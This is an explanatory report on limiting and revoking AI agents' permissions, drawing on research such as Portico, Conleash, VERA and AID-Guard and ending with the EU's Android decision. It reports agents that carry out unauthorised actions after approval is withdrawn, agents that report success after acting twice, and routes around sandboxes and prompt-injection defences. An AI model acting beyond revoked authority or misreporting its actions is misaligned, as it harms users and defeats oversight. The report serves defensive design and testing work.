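An assistant may need a permission for only part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes Portico, a system that ends such a permission when the step that justified it is over. Before work starts, a contract lists what the assistant may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each additional permission, and what is always forbidden.

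In one example, a coding agent has to carry a change from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and requests access to the second when needed. Portico finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file, the permitted operations and the current epoch. When the software's tests pass, Portico withdraws the handle by removing the permission from the options given to the model and refusing any later attempt to use the handle.

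The event that ends a permission has to come from a source the model doesn't control. Portico accepts the result of a test it started itself, a step recorded by the software managing the task, or a decision by an authenticated person. The model can't end a permission by writing that it has finished, or reopen a closed one by explaining why it needs more time.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten test runs. Afterwards, Portico refused all ten attempts to use the old permission, while the other system allowed all ten. In six more cases, run with a live model and covering file changes, version control and network access, Portico blocked every action attempted after the task ended, while the other system allowed all six. The tests are small and the results follow closely from the design,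 so they show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

Agents complete fewer tasks with Portico. In one group of 185 tasks, they completed 161, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. In additional tests on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42, compared with all 42 when permissions stayed open for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some agents didn't ask again. Agents still need to be able to request more permissions. When Portico allowed only the initial ones, success in the first group fell from 87% to 21%.

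Permission to pay the plumber should end when the bank confirms the payment, not when the assistant reports that the invoice is paid. If the confirmation gets lost, the system should treat the payment as possibly made, as AID-Guard does, and not keep the permission open for another attempt. Closing a permission also doesn't recall work the assistant has already passed on. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that queued or delegated work can continue after someone cancels the task or revokes its token.

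### What a remembered approval should depend on

If every permission ends with its task, the assistant must ask again whenever the same need returns. Zhang and colleagues point out that PAuth's task rule eliminates the attacks by preventing the reuse that remembered approvals are meant to provide. Someone who pays the same window cleaner every month would have to confirm every payment. Too many such requests also weaken security because, as Surapani and colleagues warn, they encourage people to choose broad options that remember an approval.

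A compromise is to reuse an approval only within limits that the user can see. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a system that offers such limits when it asks for approval. For example, the user can allow email attachments from one folder to one recipient, rather than all future emails with attachments. Conleash describes each action by its effect and by the source, destination and sensitivity of its data. Actions within the approved limits proceed, and any others lead to a new prompt. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

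On 984 recorded sequences of actions, Conleash let 98.3% of harmless actions through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's approval. On 50 real sessions, it caught 95.5% of these boundary crossings (278 of 291). In a study with 16 people, participants chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when these had limits as when they covered a whole tool, and 15 preferred Conleash to the alternatives. These results are encouraging for usability, but making consent easier also increases the number of stored permissions, so each one needs a clear end in addition to its limits.

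Zhang and colleagues recommend storing the facts that made the approval reasonable and checking them again before each reuse. If one has changed in a way that matters, the system should ask again and show the user what changed. They leave open which facts different kinds of tools require. For payments the list is fairly short, and a standing permission to pay the window cleaner could work as follows.

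| Fact stored with the approval | When the assistant should ask again |
|---|---|
| Account number, not just the name | The saved payee has a new account |
| Maximum amount | The bill exceeds it |
| One payment per month | The month's payment has already gone out or may have |
| Purpose, such as the regular cleaning bill | The payment comes up during an unrelated task |
| The payment tool and what it does | An update changes where the tool sends money or data |
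| End date or closing event | The contract with the cleaner has ended |

The list includes the tool because a tool's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Zhou and Zhang argue that if a tool begins forwarding data to an outside service, for example, the system should reconsider whether the old grant still applies. They also show why a limit has to cover the whole task. If an assistant may buy one item and lets each of two helper agents buy one, the helpers can buy two items in total without either exceeding its own limit.

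A payment's purpose is the hardest fact to check. The bank can compare an account number or count payments, but it can't check whether the windows were cleaned. The system can record whether the payment came from the user's own request, a schedule the user set up or a message the assistant read. A payment prompted by a message should need a new confirmation, even when every other fact matches.

Paying the plumber's invoice doesn't justify a standing permission. The user may not need another repair for years, and confirming one more payment then would take a few seconds. An assistant should offer to remember an approval only when the user has a recurring need, and the default should be to approve only the current payment.

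## Revoking authority while work is under way

A permission should end with its task, but it may have to end sooner if the user changes their mind while the assistant is still working. Suppose the user disconnects the assistant moments after approving the 40-euro payment to the plumber. The service that issued the authority has to record the revocation, and the revocation has to reach every component that checks authority. Copies of the token and any authority the assistant has passed to helper agents must stop working. Queued work must stop before it takes effect.

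A "disconnected" message may appear on the phone when only part of this has happened. Zhu and Wang point out that an acknowledged cancellation shows only that a service accepted or attempted the request. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents and found that each had at least one configuration in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. In three of them, a tool that stopped cleanly when it ran one way kept going when it ran in a separate thread, and users cannot see which way a tool is running.

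Revocation also cannot take back information the assistant has already obtained. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can remain after access to its source ends, so an assistant that has lost access to the user's email may still have a copy of the invoice.

### How long revoked authority keeps working

A self-contained token carries its own expiry time and signature, so the bank's server can check it without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the server doesn't find out about a revocation. Suppose the token has 10 minutes left when the user disconnects the assistant, and the server allows 1 minute for differences between clocks. The token can then be used for up to

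10 minutes + 1 minute = 11 minutes

With a status lookup, the server asks the issuer whether the authority is still valid. Asking before every payment leaves almost no exposure if the issuer's record is current, but each payment has to wait for the answer. Many servers therefore reuse an answer for a short time. If the server keeps it for 30 seconds, and a revocation takes 5 seconds to reach the system that answers lookups, the exposure is up to

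30 seconds + 5 seconds = 35 seconds

The issuer can instead notify every server that checks the token as soon as the user disconnects the assistant. The token then works only until the notice arrives, but if a notice is lost, the token keeps working on that server until it expires. This method therefore needs a second safeguard, such as a short token lifetime or a rule that a server refuses requests when it hasn't received a message from the issuer recently.

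Advancing the epoch revokes everything issued under the old value at once, but only at checkers that have received the new one. If the bank keeps the epoch in the same database as the account and reads it in the transaction that makes the payment, revoked authority cannot be used to make a payment once the bank has recorded the change. Each assistant should have its own epoch, because advancing a single epoch for the whole account would disconnect all the user's assistants.

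| Method | Exposure after revocation | On an offline phone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token | Remaining lifetime plus clock tolerance, or 11 minutes in the example | Works until it expires by the phone's clock |
| Status lookup, reused for 30 seconds | 30 seconds plus the delay in spreading the news | Works until the last answer is 30 seconds old, then the phone must refuse |
| Pushed notice | Delivery time, or until expiry if the notice gets lost | Works until it expires or the phone reconnects |
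| Epoch | None if the bank reads the current value as it pays, otherwise the delay in receiving it | Works until it expires or the phone receives the new value |

The last column matters for actions that take effect on the phone itself, such as deleting a file. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) describe *VERA*, a design for revoking authority that agents pass to one another. They acknowledge that a local check is exact only for revocations the checker has already seen.

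A revocation made on the offline phone can stop the assistant there at once, but it doesn't reach the bank, and the assistant's cloud service may still hold a token for the same account. The phone should therefore show the disconnection as pending until the bank confirms it.

The possible damage also depends on how fast the assistant can act. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it by multiplying the rate of operations by the length of the exposure. An assistant that can send an order every 5 seconds could send 132 orders in 11 minutes, but only 7 in 35 seconds. If it is authorised to make only one payment to the plumber, it can make at most that one payment in either case. Fast revocation therefore matters most for broad or standing permissions.

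### When the payment is already on its way

Revocation can stop a payment only until the bank accepts the order, which is the last decision needed for the payment to go ahead.

| When the revocation takes effect | What should happen to the 40 euros |
|---|---|
| Before the phone sends the order | The phone discards the order |
| While the order is in a queue or on its way | The bank refuses the order when it arrives |
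| After the bank has accepted the order | The payment stands, and the user may need a refund |

The middle case is a race between the payment order and the revocation. Timestamps from the phone and the bank's server can't reliably show which came first, because their clocks may differ. Zhu and Wang instead go by which one the receiving service logs first. If the bank logs the revocation first, it refuses the payment. Otherwise the payment stands, even if the user pressed the button a second before the order arrived. The bank also has to check for a revocation and accept the order in one indivisible step, or a revocation could arrive between the check and the acceptance.

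Once a bank has accepted an assistant's order to pay a plumber, revoking the assistant's authority does not bring the money back. Zhu and Wang note that AID-Guard does not assume that revocation has cancelled a submitted order, and checks what happened to it. The component that checks needs permission to look up the payment after the assistant has lost access. A design that removes all access at once could leave no way to tell the user whether the plumber has been paid.

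A refund is a new action that needs its own authority. The disconnected assistant no longer has any, so the user has to ask the plumber or the bank for the refund. The phone should show a message such as "Assistant disconnected. The bank had already accepted one payment of 40 euros."

### Checking authority at the moment of payment

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a general rule for such races called commit-time authorisation. When a service is about to make a change permanent, it must have at least one complete justification that is valid at that moment. A justification consists of:

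- a live grant
- current versions of the facts that the approval relied on
- completion of any steps that had to come first
- a match with the exact action
- permission for this branch of the task to continue

If C is the set of available justifications, the rule is

allow the action only if some J in C is valid at commit

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the user approves version 1 of the plumber's invoice, then approves a corrected version 2, and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live, and the second is for the current version. If the bank checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, it will find both, even though no live approval covers version 2. But if two holders of a joint account have each approved the same payment and one withdraws their approval, the other's is enough.

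Some products have had flaws of this kind. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, describing flaws that have all since been fixed. In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on, such as a script or a policy, had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is in other products.

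Telling the assistant about a revocation helps but isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the test withdrew the approval or changed another relevant fact. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised action when the service itself did not check.

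| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. In the runs without a signal, the agents had no way to detect some of the changes. But even when their ordinary tools could have revealed a change, the agents completed the task without authority in 55% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. The status tool helped GPT because GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, whereas Sonnet did so in only 12.

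Even an agent that always checks for approval can miss a revocation that comes after its last check, so the service making the change has to check as well. Santos-Grueiro tested this with one service holding the approvals and another making the changes. When the approval ended after the earlier checks had passed, four simpler arrangements, including two that checked the approval again before the change, still let the change through in every run.

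In the arrangement that worked, the approval service checks that the approval is still live and then issues a single-use reservation for the exact change. The reservation expires after a short time, and the service that makes the change uses it up in the same step. In the tests, the approval service refused to issue a reservation once the approval had ended.

A reservation that already exists can outlast a revocation, though. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, a machine-checked proof limits its use to

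τ + 2ε

after issue. With a 10-minute reservation and clocks accurate to 30 seconds, that is again 11 minutes. But a reservation only has to last while two servers complete one operation. In tests on cloud machines with 16 simultaneous requests for different items, at least 99.69% finished within a 300-millisecond reservation. Servers that communicate directly can therefore reduce the exposure to well under a second.

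Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only in simulated time. The exposure would disappear completely only if the approval service could cancel reservations or both services committed together.

### When the assistant has passed its authority on

An assistant may delegate parts of a task to other agents, and several assistants may share one agent. For example, the user's household assistant and bookkeeping assistant might use the same payment agent, which uses a receipt agent run by another company. If the user withdraws the household assistant's right to use the payment agent, the bookkeeping assistant should still be able to use it.

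VERA represents these relationships as a graph G, in which each edge is a signed delegation from one agent to another. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to the user. When the user withdraws a delegation e, the agents that lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

This is the set of agents that the user's authority reached before the withdrawal but no longer reaches. Here the set is empty, because the user's authority still reaches the payment agent and the receipt agent through the bookkeeping assistant. If the household assistant had been their only connection to the user, both would have lost their authority.

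Liu and colleagues compared VERA's rule with two simpler ones on 1,960 withdrawals, using delegation records from agents they had run. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result in only 35.7% of cases, because it also stopped agents that had another valid source of authority. Revoking only within one organisation was right in 49.0% of cases and failed in all 880 cases that required revocation across organisations. VERA was right every time because its rule defined the correct answer. Liu and colleagues also wrote the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often real assistants would have these problems.

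When a user withdraws several delegations at once, an agent can keep authority it should have lost if the system works out the effect of each withdrawal separately. Suppose the user disconnects both assistants. In each calculation, the payment agent still has authority through the other assistant, so the agent keeps it. In tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches. When the user presses "disconnect everything", the system therefore has to remove all the delegations before working out which agents still have authority.

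Under VERA's rule, one valid chain is enough, so the rule doesn't suit a business account that requires two approvals. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems. The checking adds little delay. Verifying the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a checker does this when it receives a revocation, not before every action.

### Certifying that nothing more can take effect

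The payment agent may still have work in progress for the household assistant, and it must not finish that work unnoticed using the bookkeeping assistant's permission. In their September 2026 paper, Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for accounting for such leftover work. Its goal is what they call root-scoped quiescence, the state in which the original permission (the root) can cause no further effects, although work under other permissions may continue.

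The procedure begins by freezing an epoch. If the current epoch is 7, a central ledger retires it and advances to 8. In the same step, the ledger finalizes the list of services and message channels that authority from epoch 7 could reach. After that, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under epoch 7, but existing authority still works at services that haven't yet been notified.

Each service then adds a fence to its own log and refuses any later action under epoch 7. Suppose the ledger retires the epoch at 14:00:00 and the bank adds its fence at 14:00:02. If the bank accepts the plumber's payment at 14:00:01, the payment stands and the bank issues a signed receipt for it. The bank refuses an order under epoch 7 that arrives at 14:00:03.

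The system must also account for everything that could still carry the old authority, including tokens, queued jobs, scheduled tasks and helper agents. It must end each item, hold a receipt showing that a service accepted it before the fence, or move it to a permission independent of the old authority. Moving an item requires a new authorisation decision and a record, and can't widen the task.

Messages between services are easy to miss. While a payment request is travelling from the mail service to the bank, both may report empty queues. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier and match every message sent with exactly one final outcome.

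A verifier combines the services' signed reports and reaches one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" certifies that no listed service will accept anything more under epoch 7. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still active. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting alone never changes this verdict to "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that the task is finished or that anyone has returned the money.

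Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases on a local system with simulated effects and no outside services. The most informative cases tested whether work already scheduled when the user cancelled would still take effect. It did in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in the one run that retired the epoch without adding a fence. The system refused the work in both runs with a fence. The fence also held after a restart and against a program with an outdated copy of the records. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

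These tests show that the fence, and not the cancellation, is what stops late work. They don't show that real banks and mail services could run the procedure. Zhu and Wang support the wider guarantee with a proof, which assumes that:

- the list of services and channels is complete
- every action passes a service that enforces the fence
- the logs survive crashes and never return to an earlier state
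- attackers don't control the services, the ledger or the signing keys

The first two assumptions are hard to meet on a phone where the assistant can also operate apps through the screen. A single service that offers no fence and no reliable status report can also block a certificate indefinitely. The procedure is therefore better suited to a company that runs most of its own services than to someone with a dozen unrelated accounts. A phone could still use the three verdicts by listing which services have confirmed the disconnection, which still have work in progress and which haven't responded.

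### When restoring old data revives old authority

Many agent systems save checkpoints to return to an earlier state after a crash. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that restoring a checkpoint does not undo what has happened outside the system. A checkpoint from before the payment to the plumber contains an approval that looks unused, and one from before the user disconnected the assistant contains a permission that looks valid. Nobody has to forge or damage anything, because the system is restoring data that was once correct. Wu and colleagues tested five agent systems and found that recovery failures were common. One of their demonstrations produced a double payment.

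Researchers have paid little attention to this risk. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that recovery can restore a revoked permission. It finds that only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back.

For payments, the best defence is to keep the record of used and revoked authority at the bank, where restoring the phone doesn't change it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse an approval after restoring an agent's earlier state. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it in both attempts, while a service that kept its own record refused it every time. The experiment was tiny, but the difference makes sense because a signature doesn't show whether an approval has already been used. Restoring the server from a backup could still make used authority valid again. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug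 report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after a saved copy was restored.

Actions that take effect on the phone have no bank to keep the record. The phone can instead use a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can only increase. Each saved copy of the permissions includes the counter's value, and the phone accepts a copy only if

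saved value = hardware value

Suppose the hardware counter and the value saved with the permissions are both 41 when the phone makes a backup. The user then disconnects the assistant, which raises the counter to 42, and the phone saves the new permissions with that value. If an attacker restores the backup, the phone compares 41 with 42 and rejects the old permissions. A key in the secure hardware has to authenticate each saved copy, because otherwise the attacker could change the 41 to 42.

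Raising the counter before saving the new permissions is safer, because the phone might crash between the two steps. If it crashes after raising the counter, the remaining copy of the permissions looks out of date, so the phone refuses it and the user has to set up the assistant again. If the phone saved first and crashed before raising the counter, the old backup would still match the counter, so the phone would accept it. A new phone has a different counter, so an assistant's permissions shouldn't transfer with an ordinary backup.

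VERA has a similar check in software. Its signed revocation log contains an entry count and a fingerprint of its history. A checker that has seen 42 entries rejects a log with only 41, or one with 42 entries and a different history. But an attacker who can restore the checker's own memory to an earlier state can erase its record of having seen 42. A hardware counter would prevent this, but neither method can detect a revocation that never reached the phone.

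## Testing a design and measuring what it costs

Anyone who builds or buys a device-side assistant can test it by making the plumber's payment go wrong in a test account with no real money, then checking what the bank did. Each test should change only one thing. If a tester alters the amount and also lets the authority expire, the bank may refuse the order because the authority has expired, and the test won't show whether the digest check works. For the same reason, the tester should record which check caused the refusal.

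| Threat | Change to the 40-euro payment | Expected refusal | Evidence from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised app | A test app without permission submits the order | The phone blocks the call, or the bank finds no valid authority | No accepted order from the test app, and an unchanged balance |
| Substitution | After approval, change the amount to 400 euros, then repeat the test for every other field | The bank finds that the digest doesn't match | A logged mismatch and no transfer |
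| Redirection | Change the account number after approval. Separately, put a false number in the invoice before approval | The bank refuses the first order. In the second test, the system warns of a new payee and waits for the user | No transfer to the false account |
| Replay | Send the accepted order again, then have the assistant request the same payment afresh | The bank returns the first result or refuses | Exactly one transfer in the ledger |
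| Stale or revoked authority | Hold the order in a queue, disconnect the assistant, then release the order | The bank finds that the authority has ended | A log showing the revocation before the order, and no transfer |

A system that refuses every payment could appear to pass most of these tests. Each test therefore needs a matching payment without the change, and that payment must go through.

The assistant's own log is weak evidence of what it did. In Li's tests of lost replies, agents usually reported success even when they had performed an action twice. Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard, their system for tracking one approval until its outcome is certain, by counting effects with a separate program that could not read AID-Guard's records. Over seven scenarios, the program counted one effect in each of the four that should have had one and none in the other three. A tester should also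 wait before counting, because a delayed order may arrive after the test seems to be over.

### Crashes, lost replies and wrong clocks

The next tests interrupt a legitimate payment.

- **Crash:** Stop each component just before and just after every change it saves. Tong and colleagues did this at six points, and after each restart the system had kept either the whole change or none of it. The most important moment is between using up the authority and making the payment. Das acknowledges that the test code for the companion draft leaves this gap open.
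- **Lost reply:** Let the bank pay, then discard its answer. The assistant should report that the outcome is unknown, and a retry should return the original result.
- **Clock change:** Set the phone's clock back after the authority has expired. The bank should still refuse, because it should rely on its own clock. The phone should also refuse a local action, such as deleting a file, if it can't establish the time.
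- **Offline:** Cut the phone's connection after the approval, disconnect the assistant from another device, and reconnect the phone. The bank should refuse the queued order.

Testers should also send many copies of an order at the same moment. Das made 100 simultaneous attempts to use one authority, and only one succeeded. All the attempts ran on one computer, so the test doesn't show whether several bank servers would agree on which copy came first.

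### Searching for unguarded paths

A tester should list every way to pay from the account and try the same unapproved payment through each. For the plumber's payment, the list includes the banking app's functions and screen, the bank's website, connected accounts, add-ons and scheduled tasks. It also helps to work backwards by finding every copy of the credentials that can move money.

Tong and colleagues checked 39 items of this kind, including credentials, server addresses, running processes and administrative routes. Twenty applied to their test system and passed, and they confirmed that the other 19 did not apply. They caution that the check covers only listed routes. To show the effect of missing one, they gave a working credential to a separate program, which made the protected change without going through AID-Guard.

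A test can easily miss a route. According to Pirch and colleagues, IronClaw, an OpenClaw-type assistant designed for security, runs tools in a sandbox when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server. A tester who tried only direct calls would wrongly conclude that the sandbox covers every tool. An update can also open a new route, so testers have to repeat the search whenever tools, credentials or network connections change.

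### Counting the model's refusals separately

An attack test can end harmlessly because the model ignored the malicious instruction, or because it obeyed and a check blocked the resulting action. Only the second outcome is evidence that the check works.

Tong and colleagues' results show how a combined figure can mislead. They first ran ordinary attack tests from AgentDojo with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The attack succeeded in 1 of 144 runs without protection, and never succeeded with either AID-Guard or Spotlighting, a method that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Spotlighting looked better because the agent completed 41 of 48 normal tasks with it, compared with only 20 with AID-Guard.

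The researchers then asked another model, Qwen3 Max, to carry out 44 attacks. Without protection, 42 succeeded, compared with 29 under Spotlighting, 14 under Progent, which writes a policy for each task, and none under AID-Guard. This is not a fair ranking, because the researchers ran all the systems through a common adapter and gave AID-Guard a correct list of approved calls. But it shows that Spotlighting's earlier perfect score depended on a model that rarely attempted the attacks.

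Finally, they removed the model and submitted the 44 attacks directly, as a fully compromised planner could. AID-Guard blocked all 44, all of which succeeded without it. It also admitted all 44 matching legitimate proposals, so it wasn't refusing everything.

Test reports should state how often the model attempted the harmful action, how often a check stopped an attempt, and how often harm followed. They should also distinguish single calls from whole attacks. For example, in the ordinary tests with both models, AID-Guard rejected 41 of 53 dangerous calls. The other 12 only read data that the user's task also allowed the agent to read, and AID-Guard stopped the later steps that the attacks needed.

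### What strict enforcement does to normal work

AID-Guard's strict profile reduced the number of normal tasks the agent completed from 41 to 20 out of 48 with DeepSeek, and from 42 to 25 with Qwen. These are losses of 43.8 and 35.4 percentage points. In 33 of the 38 tasks that failed only with AID-Guard, the agent called an approved function with values that differed from the approved ones. Some of these differences, such as a message worded another way, could be harmless.

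In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues compared this profile with two looser ones.

| Profile | What one approval allows | Normal tasks completed, DeepSeek | Normal tasks completed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one use | One call with exactly the approved values | 12 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Typed, one use | One call in which the agent may fill in marked blanks, read part of an approved group of items or request fewer results | 14 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
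| Typed, three uses | Up to three such calls | 22 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

Agents completed nine or ten more tasks under the loosest profile than under the strict one, and no attack succeeded in 864 runs across the three profiles. The size of the gain is uncertain because each model completed eight fewer tasks under the strict profile in this experiment than in the first, a difference almost as large as the one between profiles.

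Letting one approval be used three times is reasonable for reading an invoice but not for paying it, because the assistant could then pay the plumber three times, for a total of 120 euros. The attack tests would not have counted the extra payments as harm, since they checked only whether the attacker had achieved their goal. A sensible policy would allow only one payment, with fixed values, and be more flexible about reading. Tong and colleagues describe the strict profile as a stress test, not a recommended default.

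### What zero failures prove

Blocking 44 out of 44 attacks does not show that the failure rate is zero. If each attack has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 44 fail is (1 − p)^44. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^44 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/44) ≈ 0.066

The result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6.6%, or one attack in 15. It would take 299 independent trials without a failure to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the bound.

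The formula gives a bound of about 0.35% for 864 runs, but those runs were not independent. They covered two models and three profiles, apparently with the same 48 combinations of task and attack repeated three times. If repetitions of one combination always end the same way, the bound is closer to 6%. Most of the runs probably also did little to test the checks. In the earlier ordinary tests without protection, attacks succeeded in 8 of 288 runs. At that rate, only about 24 of the 864 runs would have caused harm without the checks.

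Even 6.6% is optimistic against a determined attacker, who won't choose attacks at random. Someone who finds one order that the checks wrongly accept can send more like it. Testing a variety of attacks is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones many times, and some testers should know the design and be free to change their attacks after each refusal.

### How often people approve without checking

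Many designs leave the last decision to the user, so testers also have to measure how well users decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't show how many of the prompts users read.

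Anthropic ran a controlled experiment to measure how closely people check approval prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with automated review. Even allowing for these doubts, the refusal rate is too low for manual approval to be a main defence.

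People outside the software industry also approve actions they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or reject every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Some may have wanted the lounge pass, so approving it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but 35% also let the assistant read private messages.

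People also judge their own vigilance poorly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants often felt highly confident while missing errors that caused no visible failure, but they readily noticed faulty work when a check failed. Surveying users would therefore be a poor way to test whether they read the prompts.

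Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission prompts disabled. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff let its Codex agent run any command beginning with "python", and such a command can start almost any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Eighty of the reports involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do.

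### What makes approval more reliable

The first remedy is to stop asking users to approve actions that can do little harm. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who face too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. An assistant could then read the plumber's invoice without asking and request approval only before paying it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes systems that group related actions into one decision or ask the user to approve a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

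Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% among those who had to approve every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules didn't reliably save time, and participants felt similarly in control under every arrangement.

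Automated review can catch much of what people miss. Anthropic's reviewer, a separate classifier, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands used in the experiment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with more hostile attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic never saw some of the attacks in that test, which makes the improvement more convincing. A miss rate of 7% is still too high for a reviewer to replace the bank's check of the exact order. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

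*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that the prompt should show whether an action can be reversed. For a payment, it could add that the bank may be unable to recover the money. Researchers could easily test whether such a warning helps. They could give people a series of ordinary payments, insert one with a false account number after 5, 20 or 50 prompts, and count how many people stop it. They should also count how many legitimate payments people refuse.

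### How much delay the checks add

The published timings come from prototypes on ordinary computers, and they differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Design | What the timing covers | Median | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das's companion draft | Issuing authority, proving possession of the key and making the final check | 0.39 milliseconds | Server with an Intel Xeon Platinum 8370C processor, running Linux |
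| AID-Guard | A complete action with a simulated service | 6.85 seconds | Computer with an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor, running Windows 11 |
| The same action without AID-Guard | The same steps without its checks | 2.92 seconds | The same computer |

Das's figure comes from 5,000 runs, 95% of which finished within 0.46 milliseconds. The test program kept its record of used authority in memory, and Das warns against presenting the result as the speed of secure hardware or a payment network. The draft also gives an illustrative, unmeasured range of 1 to 20 milliseconds for protected checks on a device.

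AID-Guard added 3.9 seconds, mostly because it repeated checks and waited for the computer to save each result. The simulated service took only about 25 milliseconds. Recovery was slower, averaging 10 seconds after a lost reply and 14.5 seconds when the system had to confirm that an action had not happened. Tong and colleagues had not optimised the prototype, so a commercial version could be much faster.

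Buyers should ask for the slowest times under load as well as the median. When the number of processes using AID-Guard's database at once rose from one to eight, the median operation time stayed near 0.58 milliseconds, but the time within which 99% of operations finished rose from 0.7 to 105 milliseconds.

Human approval often takes longer than any of these checks. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. An extra 4 seconds would hardly matter for the plumber's invoice, but an assistant that taps on a screen could hit another app that appeared in that time, as in the Android study.

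## Deciding which outside assistants may have system access

Tests like these could also be used to decide which assistants get system access on a phone. On Android, Google has so far kept the deepest access almost entirely for Gemini. Users can install ChatGPT or Claude, but can't give either the same power over other apps. In 2026 the European Union ordered Google to change this, so someone now has to decide, by fixed dates, which outside assistants qualify.

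The order is based on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. It also lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from compromising the system's integrity, if it justifies them. A gatekeeper may therefore restrict another company's assistant to protect the phone's integrity, but not to shield its own assistant from competition.

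The Brussels economic think tank Bruegel (2026) explains that the law applies before anyone has proved harm to competition because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, users may have settled on the assistant that came with their phone.

### What Google has to open

The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its decision on Android on 16 July 2026. The Commission's summary, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists 11 features in four groups. Google may reserve five of the features for assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards.

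| Purpose | Features open to any assistant the user allows | Features Google may restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Home button or navigation handle; wake word | None |
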